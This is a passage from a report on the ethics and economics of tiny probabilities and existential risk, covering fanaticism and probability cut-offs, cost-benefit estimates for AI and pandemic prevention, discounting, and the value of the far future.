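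One of Wilkinson's arguments concerns things we can't affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains it with a simplified case, to which this report adds numbers. You can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 101. You also know of a distant planet, but not how many people live there. There is a 1% chance that it is empty and, for each number from 1 to 100, a 0.99% chance that exactly that many people live there. Your gamble succeeds if the planet is empty and fails otherwise. The table counts everyone on both planets.

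| Total number of lives | Chance if you save one for certain | Chance if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble moves 0.01% of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else. It therefore stochastically dominates the safe choice, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Almost everyone agrees that a dominant option is better.

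If lives on a planet we cannot affect should make no difference to what we do here, the gamble must also be better when we leave the planet out. The same argument works for a chance of one in a trillion, given a larger prize and a wider range of possible populations. So anyone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes either choose a dominated option or let distant lives they cannot affect change their decision. Wilkinson presents this as an updated form of the "Egyptology objection", named after the odd implication that we would have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do now.

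In another version, the planet's population is unrelated to the gamble. Someone who rejects fanaticism may then know that they would prefer the safe choice whatever they learned about the planet, yet have to gamble while they know nothing about it. Wilkinson adds that rejecting fanaticism leads people either to judge two choices differently when one is a scaled-up copy of the other, or to be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability.

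### Games with unlimited prizes

The principles behind the planet argument cause problems when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2^n happy lives if this takes n flips. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value (2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4, 8 × 1/8 and so on), so the total is infinite.

A worse version of the game always pays one life fewer. If events elsewhere make no difference, playing the better game on both planets must be better than playing the worse one on both. But a second coin can link the two worse games by choosing one planet to receive a single life, while the other receives twice the better game's prize, minus one. Each planet then has exactly the chances that the worse game offers, but together they always receive the same total as two copies of the better game. The better pair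 would therefore have to be both better than the worse pair and equally good.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes how defenders of fanaticism could retreat to a weaker principle, that distant events make no difference when they are independent of the gambles here. This principle still supports fanaticism, and it avoids this contradiction because the linked games are not independent.

A fanatic can also end up paying for nothing. Suppose she holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays one extra life on top of the usual prize. Once she learns the result, she can pay $100 to exchange it for a new game without the extra life. She will do so whatever the result is, because she values a new game more than any finite prize, and every result is finite. If she foresees this, she will prefer to pay $50 in advance to rule out the exchange. She has then spent $50 to keep a ticket she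 could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

Both problems involve unlimited prizes, which no real lottery offers. Philosophers disagree about whether we should still trust a principle in finite cases if it fails in infinite ones.

### A ceiling on value

Fanaticism is false if there is a limit to how much any outcome can count. An agent with bounded utility multiplies each outcome's probability by a utility that rises with the outcome's value but never exceeds a fixed limit. Standard axioms for expected utility typically imply that utility is bounded in this way.

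Suppose you score a life of y further happy years as y / (y + 100), so that no life can score more than 1. You would accept the devil's first five offers, which give you a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. You would refuse the sixth however many years he promised, because even a score of 1 would not make up for the extra risk.

Capping the score is called the timid option, and the strongest objection to it is that it can be too cautious. Kosonen points out that if the score measures lives saved, there is some large number of people such that saving them for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number, however large. Raising the ceiling means the problem arises only at larger numbers, but a very high ceiling brings back verdicts that seem fanatical.

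A ceiling may also do little to reduce the weight of a small change in the risk of extinction. Tarsney observes that philosophers usually discuss a choice between a sure thing and a long shot. But for voters and people who work to prevent extinction, the outcome is uncertain whatever they do, and they can slightly change its probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that history has a total value of 100 if humanity dies out soon and 900 if it survives, and that the chance of early extinction is 1%. A government can either add one unit of value for certain or reduce the risk of extinction. Under expected value, the two options are equally good if the reduction is 0.125 percentage points. If each history is instead scored as V / (V + 100), where V is its total value, scores have a ceiling of 1, with extinction scoring 0.5 and survival 0.9. A reduction of only 0.031 points is then enough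 to match the extra unit. The required reduction is about a quarter as large because an extra unit adds little to the score of a future that is already close to the ceiling.

### Dominance as the only rule

*Tiny probabilities of great value* summarises a different solution from Tarsney, who proposes that people are rational as long as they follow stochastic dominance, even if they don't maximise expected value.

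On its own, this would permit almost any choice. Someone could choose to save one life for certain over a 99.9% chance of saving a billion, because the safe option is more likely to save at least one. But as in the planet example, uncertainty about the rest of the world can make a gamble dominant. With enough of this background uncertainty, options with higher expected value dominate the others, though more is needed when they depend on tiny probabilities of vast prizes.

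Suppose we measure the value of everything we cannot affect in lives, and our uncertainty about it follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10 billion lives. This distribution has a peak in the middle and tails that fall off exponentially. Saving one life for certain reduces the chance that the total falls below any given very low level by one part in 10 billion. A gamble that wins an enormous prize with probability p reduces that chance by a proportion p. The gamble can therefore dominate only if p is at least about 1 in 10 billion. Below that, no prize is large enough for the gamble to dominate, so the rule allows either choice.

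So the rule can explain why ordinary small chances deserve full weight while Pascal may refuse the mugger. But it also has the implication criticized as absurd in the Egyptology objection. If historians or astronomers learned more about lives that nobody can now affect, the probability below which a chance may be ignored would change, and a charity's donors might have different duties. The result also depends on the tails of the distribution, and few people could say with confidence which distribution describes their uncertainty about the universe. With an ordinary bell curve, whose tails thin out faster, no gamble that could fail would ever dominate a sure saving of life.

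### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct answer to the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the early eighteenth century as a solution to the St Petersburg game, which he had invented. The approach requires a threshold below which probabilities count as zero, and Kosonen collects some that later writers have proposed.

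The naturalist Buffon set the cut-off for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, a risk reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 would die within 24 hours, because he thought nobody would worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he assumes that fifty tails in a row will not happen, but he thinks people may reasonably choose different cut-offs. Nicholas Smith argues only that ignoring such small chances is permissible.

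Buffon's example shows the main difficulty, which is that small risks accumulate. A man who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. Even if the rate never rose with age, he would have a 52% chance of dying within twenty years. He can ignore the risk when he plans his afternoon, but if he ignores it every day, he will never prepare for his death by writing a will.

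Suppose a government adopts Buffon's cut-off, ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, and faces a 1 in 20,000 chance of total loss each year. If it considers one year at a time, it will never act, even though the risk over a century is about 0.5%, fifty times the cut-off.

Ignoring small probabilities can lead someone to approve a series of policies that each look like an improvement but together produce no net gain. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely ways the future could go. One policy adds one life in every future but takes 10,000 lives from the first. Someone who ignores chances of 1 in 10,000 will approve it. They will also approve a policy that adds one life in every future and takes 10,000 from the second, and so on through all 10,000 futures. After the last policy, every future has gained 10,000 lives and lost 10,000.

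Tarsney proves a general version of this result. To be consistent, anyone who ignores small shifts in probability must reject at least one of three principles: preferences should not run in circles, a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and any outcome could be improved.

For the simpler problem of repeated risks, Monton and Smith say that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together and should not ignore a risk if the total is above the cut-off. The government would then have to take the 0.5% risk over the century seriously. This seems right, but no one can apply the cut-off until someone has decided which choices and risks belong together.

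### Which outcomes belong together?

The same difficulty arises within a single choice. Extinction may be fairly likely over the next hundred years but very unlikely in any particular hour. If a one-in-six risk were spread evenly over the century's roughly 877,000 hours, each hour would carry a risk of about 1 in 5 million, well below the cut-offs of Buffon and Condorcet. Someone who applied those cut-offs to each hour as a separate outcome could ignore the whole risk. Kosonen regards that as absurd but finds no obvious rule for how to divide the outcomes.

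Tail discounting is one way around the problem. It ranks all possible futures from worst to best and leaves out a small slice of probability at each end, instead of ignoring individual outcomes. Dividing an outcome more finely does not change its place in the ranking, so the result no longer depends on how outcomes are grouped.

Tail discounting would disregard the mugger's prize, which lies at the far end of the list of outcomes, but not necessarily extinction. Kosonen argues that extinction is probably in the middle, because there is a reasonable chance of a better future and a reasonable chance of one with so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction. Extinction would then count in full even if its probability were tiny. Someone who thinks that nothing could be worse than extinction would place it at the bottom and could ignore it if its probability were below the cut-off.

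The method violates one of the standard axioms of expected utility, and a series of choices can lead a person who follows it to a sure loss.

### The catastrophe and the act that prevents it

Even if a catastrophe is fairly likely, any one person's chance of preventing it may be tiny. Kosonen gives rough estimates of what a donor could achieve with $10,000. Those for AI assume that spending $1 billion would cut the risk by a hundredth.

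| Cause of catastrophe | Chance within 100 years | Chance that $10,000 prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 33,000 trillion |
| Pandemic | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 50 trillion |
| AI | At least 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

Buffon's cut-off would let the donor ignore the asteroid and the pandemic but not the AI catastrophe. It would also rule out all three donations. Under Monton's cut-off, all three catastrophes would count, as would every donation except the one for asteroids.

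What Kosonen calls state discounting is a way to ignore a donation's possible effect without ignoring the catastrophe. The donor divides the possibilities into three: the catastrophe happens whatever the donor does, it doesn't happen whatever the donor does, or the donation determines whether it happens. If the third is unlikely enough, the donor leaves it out.

State discounting can recommend a plainly worse option. In one of Kosonen's examples, humanity has a billion years left on Earth, and two space programmes might extend this. Suppose the cut-off is just above 2%.

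| Chance of event | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is never worse than Programme 2 and sometimes better. But its chance of five billion years is only 2%, so the rule leaves it out, and the remaining possibilities average about 1.03 billion years. For Programme 2, the rule leaves out only a 1% chance of five billion years and counts a 4% chance of two billion, so the average is about 1.04 billion. The rule therefore favours Programme 2, the worse programme.

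Buffon's cut-off also fails when many people act. Suppose an asteroid is coming and 100,000 stations could each fire at it, with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. If all of them fire, the chance of success is more than 99%. But if each crew uses the cut-off to treat its own chance as zero, and firing has a small downside, nobody fires and the asteroid kills everyone.

Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities must consider what everyone in a similar position could achieve together. This helps to distinguish real prevention from Pascal's mugging. A hundred thousand independent attempts at prevention can add up to a good chance of success, but a hundred thousand payments to the mugger are no more likely to succeed than one, because they all depend on whether he has magic powers.

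Combining people's efforts does not settle every case. Kosonen estimates that spending a billion dollars on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That is above Condorcet's cut-off but only a tenth of Buffon's, so at the same rate of return, donors would have to spend $10 billion to reach Buffon's. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. If it includes future generations or people on other planets, then what one person should do depends on the choices of people they will never meet, and the Egyptology objection applies again.

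Tarsney suggests that people should focus on how things turn out rather than on their own chance of making a difference. A vote might raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to very slightly more. This can be described as a tiny chance of deciding the election, but neither victory nor defeat is improbable.

### What depends on fanaticism

The case for prevention by governments mostly does not depend on tiny probabilities. In the surveys described earlier, the median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 were 1% and 6%. If a worldwide programme could remove a tenth of that risk, its chance of preventing extinction would be between 1 in 1,000 and 6 in 1,000. That is above every cut-off mentioned here, so the probability would not be too small to count. People could still reject the programme because they thought that the estimates were too high, that the programme wouldn't work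 or that it would cost too much.

The case for a single donation can depend much more on giving full weight to tiny differences in probability. Kosonen compares the donations in the table with malaria nets, which would save about 2.5 lives for the same $10,000. Pandemic prevention would have to protect an expected 125 trillion future lives to do as much good, more than 15,000 times the number of people now alive. Someone with bounded utility or a strict cut-off may reject this argument, because it multiplies a difference of 1 in 50 trillion by an enormous and uncertain number.

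Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. Bostrom concludes that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion people. Almost all the value in this argument comes from probabilities as small as the mugger's. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike such reasoning should accept that rational people may have no settled preference in extreme cases, rather than adopt the opposite rule of always refusing long shots, which creates loops.

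The risk in Kent's calculation for RHIC, one in fifty million, is below the cut-offs of Buffon and Condorcet but tens of millions of times above Monton's. Someone can agree with Kent that this risk should count in full and still refuse to pay the mugger, because giving full weight to one small probability doesn't commit them to giving full weight to every smaller one. But they will have to stop accepting the devil's offers at some point, and wherever they stop, the offer they refuse will look almost as good as the one they just accepted.

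## How much should people alive today pay to avoid total loss?

Governments put a price on small chances of death whenever they decide whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth the cost. Some economists have applied the same price to the risk of human extinction. Their main calculations count only people alive today.

### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would together pay for a reduction in risk that saves one of them on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

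*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes how economists estimate the value of a statistical life. Some ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. Others look at what people spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or how much extra employers have to offer for dangerous work. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

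These people were weighing money against a small risk of death, not certain death. Most could not raise $10 million to save their own lives, and few would agree to die for it. The $10 million figure holds for small risks because a small payment barely changes how someone lives. A large payment leaves less for food and housing, so the amount people will pay rises more slowly than the risk.

The table gives an example, with no interest, in which a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of her present consumption and an extra dollar would matter four times as much to her if her consumption halved. Amounts are percentages of one year's consumption.

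| Risk of death removed | Price at the small-risk rate | Most she would pay within one year | Most she would pay over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% | 18% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | 153% |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% | 643% |

For a 0.01% risk, the three prices match. For a 10% risk, the small-risk rate implies that she would give up 18 years of consumption, but she would actually give up less than six and a half years' worth over a decade.

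### Jones's calculation

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts by valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than the annual US GDP per head of about $85,000. The payment would protect perhaps 40 years of remaining life, and people could spread it over ten or twenty years at 5% to 10% of income a year. Paying the full amount is worthwhile only if it removes the whole 1% risk.

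Covid-19 is a rough comparison. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people avoided a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. This shows that people will bear large costs to avoid a small chance of death, but it doesn't establish that 4% was the right amount, and Jones doesn't claim it was.

To find the right amount, he imagines people who spend a share s of their income on reducing a single risk of extinction and consume the rest. They should keep spending until the next dollar would do as much good as consumption as it would as protection. This gives the condition:

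s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious value is 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. With a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and s is also about 1.8% of income.

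His fuller model specifies how the risk responds to spending. In the main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. The optimal policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

| Change to the main case | Recommended share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
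| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending, as in the main case if the risk were 0.1% or if spending were a fifth as effective.

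In the abstract of his National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Jones gives the same $10 million and $100,000 figures and says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The 15.8% figure comes from his March 2025 draft. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, repeats the average of just over 8% and puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion.

### Does 15.8% follow from $10 million?

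The detailed results are hard to reconcile with the starting assumption that a life is worth $10 million. In the main case, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at that value. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000.

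The draft's equations seem to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If people give up consumption in all ten years, the same equations give a recommended spending level of 15.8% for a 10% risk of extinction, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and zero for any risk below about 2.4%. The 1.8% from the simpler condition is also correct for one year of spending, but over a decade it becomes about 0.18% a year.

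Prevention can still be a bargain, because the main case is pessimistic about how much spending reduces the risk. Jones ended an August 2025 slide presentation with a more modest claim, that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Over ten years this would cost each American about $2,900, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, which summarizes a different model, also finds that even unlikely catastrophes justify very large spending on AI safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not developing the technology at all.

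### A programme that passes an ordinary test

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures instead of a share of GDP, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect these measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people.

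The world will have fewer than nine billion people for the next decade, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million,

0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 lives saved on average

At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

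These figures are deliberately cautious. If the programme cut the risk by 0.5 points, which they think more likely, then with a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit would be more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Even with the cautious assumptions, about 0.06 points would be enough, but nobody has measured the effect. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to picture a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They have better evidence for the pandemic measures. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than they expect the measures to cost, and it doesn't depend on any estimate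 of an unprecedented disaster.

Per dollar, their programme removes about thirty times as much risk as spending the first year's GDP does in Jones's main case. The two models cover different disasters, but the gap is plausible because the first few billion dollars can go to the cheapest and most neglected measures. Prevention may therefore be excellent value at $40 billion a year but poor value at $4 trillion.

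The same test limits what governments should pay. On the cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme for the same 0.1-point reduction in risk would fail it for the United States alone, though several countries could all gain by sharing the cost. Permanent underground colonies would also fail because they would save few people alive today, even if their residents could rebuild civilisation after a disaster.

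Shulman and Thornley see this limit as an advantage of the argument, because one that gave enormous weight to people not yet born would require sacrifices that voters would reject. Shulman and Thornley would still let governments fund refuges if citizens wanted to pay for them, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

### Is extinction the sum of its deaths?

Both calculations price extinction by adding up the value of every life lost. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) objects that the usual estimates of the value of life come from dangers such as car accidents, which leave nearly everyone else alive. She therefore looks at what the United States spends on protection against asteroids.

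By a generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on an asteroid defence programme that may have lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is about 4,080 lives saved on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones values a life lost ten years from now at $7.5 million.

The low spending could mean that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, that they find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or that governments respond badly to such probabilities. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Countries also have a reason to leave the work to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing. Low spending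 is therefore good evidence that governments will not readily spend what Jones recommends, but it does not reliably show how much people value their own safety.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, also asks whether extinction is the same as the death of every individual. It would be for someone who cared only about her own survival, because a 1% chance of dying is the same whether or not everyone else dies too. But most people also want their children, friends and countries to outlive them, so adding up what each person would pay to protect herself probably gives too low a total.

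### When the expected loss has no limit

Valuing a life at $10 million limits the loss from extinction to that amount per person, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction counts as a $10 loss for each person, however terrible extinction may be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed with his "dismal theorem" that, without such a limit, extreme outcomes can be likely enough and bad enough to make the expected loss infinite. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis then cannot give a sensible answer.

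Many economic models assume that losing a dollar does more harm the poorer someone is, and that this harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The theorem combines this assumption with a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse.

Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails for dangers outside human experience. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, nobody has enough data to know how wide the curve is, and allowing for the possibility that it is very wide makes extreme outcomes more likely. For climate change, he guessed, using numbers he called extremely crude, that if governments acted only gradually, warming over about two centuries had a 5% chance of exceeding 10 °C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20 °C.

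*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gives a simpler version of the theorem. In it, consumption might fall to a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of its present level. Each further tenfold fall is less likely but does more harm, and the expected loss depends on whether the probability falls faster than the harm grows. The table applies this to two of the paper's examples.

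| How much rarer each further tenfold fall is | How much more harm it does | Its contribution to the expected loss | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 times | 32 times | A tenth of the one before | Finite |
| 100 times | 316 times | About three times the one before | Infinite |

Both examples have fat tails, but only the second gives an infinite loss. The theorem therefore holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to poverty.

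Nordhaus also doubts that any loss should count as infinite. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Without a limit on the harm, the world should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks this fanaticism about losses is unrealistic because societies tolerate very small risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. If eight billion people each valued their lives at $10 million, paying the $10 trillion would make sense only if the chance of impact were above 1 in 8,000.

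Nordhaus adds that the theorem by itself has no implications for policy. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would give no reason to choose one policy over another, however terrible they were. He also compared the theorem with past economic disasters and found that the tail of their distribution did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply. This point is weaker, because economic records don't include any case in which a country's whole population died out.

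Capping the possible loss keeps the expected loss finite, but its size then depends on the cap. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls at least tenfold, and that a tenfold fall does one unit of harm. Suppose also that each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely and does a hundred times as much harm. If losses are capped at 10,000 units, the expected loss is about 1.1 units. It rises to about 11 units with a cap of one million, and to about 110 with a cap of 100 million.

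Weitzman recognised this in his original paper, where he made the loss finite by adding something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. He expected that value to be very large, but nobody knows how large it is. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form.

Analysts can test whether a problem is this sensitive. Nordhaus uses the example of deciding how far from a fault line people may build. An analyst can find the safe distance for the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then in a thousand, then in ten thousand. If the distance levels off, the analyst can leave out rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, there is no best distance, and the choice depends entirely on how rare an earthquake the analyst chooses to stop at.

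### What is a dollar worth in a hundred years?

Economists normally give a future benefit less weight than the same benefit today. At a discount rate of r a year, $1 in t years is worth $1 / (1 + r)^t now. Over a century, small differences in the rate greatly change this present value.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 in 100 years | Eight billion deaths in 100 years count the same as |
|---|---|---|
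| 1% | 37 cents | 3 billion deaths now |
| 3% | 5 cents | 416 million deaths now |
| 7% | 0.1 cents | 9 million deaths now |

US agencies have used discount rates between 2% and 7%, according to Shulman and Thornley. The choice of rate matters less for Shulman and Thornley's argument because the benefits they consider come within ten years. At 7%, a benefit ten years away loses about half its value, while one a century away loses almost all of it.

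Discounting has three separate causes. People are impatient and would rather have good things sooner. If people are richer in the future, an extra dollar will matter less to them. And there may be no one left to receive it. A common approximation adds the three together:

discount rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption + hazard rate

Here γ measures falling value, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The discount rate is 3% if impatience is 0.9%, consumption grows by 1% a year, γ is 2 and the hazard rate is 0.1%.

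Growing wealth is a reason to discount future money but not future lives, because richer people will pay more to stay alive. Lashkari lists estimates that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. If that value grows by 1% a year, preventing a death in a hundred years is worth about 14% as much as preventing one today, compared with 5% if it stayed constant.

The hazard rate reflects a real chance that the benefit never arrives. By itself, a hazard of 0.1% a year lowers the value of $1 in a century only to about 90 cents. Jones suggests adding other existential risks to his model this way. But a programme that lowers the hazard also makes every later benefit more likely to arrive, so treating the rate as fixed misses part of the benefit of prevention.

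Impatience is easiest to defend when people weigh their own later years against the present. It is a moral question whether impatience also justifies giving less weight to other people because they live later, and we cannot answer it by looking at market interest rates.

Consumption could also shrink. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it grows by 1% a year and a 1% chance that it falls by 1.5% a year, which would leave people after a century with about a fifth of what they have now. With the other figures unchanged, $1 in a hundred years is worth 5 cents in the first case and $7.50 in the second, because it would go to people in desperate need. The average, weighted by probability, is 13 cents, so a 1% chance of long decline more than doubles the value of the dollar. In this way, as Weitzman argued, a small chance of a very bad outcome can matter more than the choice of discount rate.

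### Several catastrophes at once

A government has to pay for protection against pandemics, nuclear war and AI from the same budget. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whom Jones cites, showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that judging such dangers one at a time can lead to serious mistakes, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one alone would be.

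Suppose the person from the first table faces five separate dangers, each with a 1% chance of killing her. Removing any one of them would cost 10% of her consumption for ten years. She would pay up to about 15% a year to remove one, so each removal is worth paying for when considered alone. But each one she pays for leaves her poorer, so paying for the next reduces her wellbeing more. The table measures wellbeing in years of her present consumption.

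| Programme | Consumption left after paying | Cost to her wellbeing | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Second | 80% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Third | 70% | 1.79 | 1.8 |
| Fourth | 60% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Fifth | 50% | 3.3 | 1.8 |

She should pay for three programmes and live with the other two risks.

Large risks can also interact in the opposite direction, with the removal of one making it more valuable to remove the other. If two dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one danger raises that chance by 25 percentage points, and then removing the other raises it by 50. Either programme might fail a cost-benefit test alone even though the two together would pass. With risks of 1%, this effect is tiny and the strain on the budget matters much more. Five ministries that each tested their own programme would approve all five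 and take half of everyone's consumption for a decade, while a single ministry assessing them together would stop at three.

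## How much does the far future add to the case for prevention?

The cost-benefit tests above counted mainly people who are alive today. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* opens with a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second about 80 million more. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse because nobody would ever be born again and all art, science and culture would end, whereas survivors of the first could rebuild over some centuries.

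Bostrom (2013) put numbers on the lives that would never be lived. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, the future holds 10^16 lives. A cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then be worth

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

or a hundred million. The Earth should stay habitable for about that long, according to *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, but the typical species lasts only about a million years. Bostrom's calculation treats the whole billion years as secure once today's danger has passed. Thorstad asks what happens if the danger never passes.

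### When the risk never falls

Thorstad uses a simple model that Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r) / r

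At a risk of 20% a century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, so the future is worth only 4v. At a risk of 0.1% a century, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they were. The cut prevents extinction with probability f × r. When it does, humanity gains the present century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The cut is therefore worth

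f × r × v/r = fv

The risk r has dropped out, so cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether it falls from 20% to 18% or from 1% to 0.9%. When the risk is higher, prevention is more likely to save the world, but a later catastrophe is likely to destroy that world sooner, and these two effects cancel exactly.

This is a problem for people who think prevention is astronomically valuable because the risk is high. The problem is worse if a programme reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, because removing one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

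Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is still worth a great deal. With eight billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of human life, so 0.1v is 80 billion years of life. But the value shrinks in proportion to the reduction. Reducing the risk by a trillionth of its level is worth less than one year of one person's life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

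In the model, if the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 0.02v for this century alone and 0.1v in total, where v is the value of one century. Counting every later century therefore multiplies the benefit by five. In general, the multiplier is 1/r, where r is the risk per century.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one if more people are alive then or people have better lives. The table shows the value of the same 10% cut when the nth century from now is worth n, n^2 or n^3 times as much as the present one.

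| Value of the nth century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| n × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| n^2 × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| n^3 × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

The last row could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. Growth makes prevention more valuable in every column, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low, because few civilisations facing a 20% risk survive long enough to benefit from the growth.

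Making the cut permanent also helps less than one might expect. Cutting the risk in every future century by 10%, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 0.56v. Even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v, because at a risk of 2% a century most civilisations would still end within a few thousand years.

### If the danger passes

The value of prevention changes completely if the present is a time of perils. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls for good to a much lower level. Let V_safe be the value of a future that begins at that lower level. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

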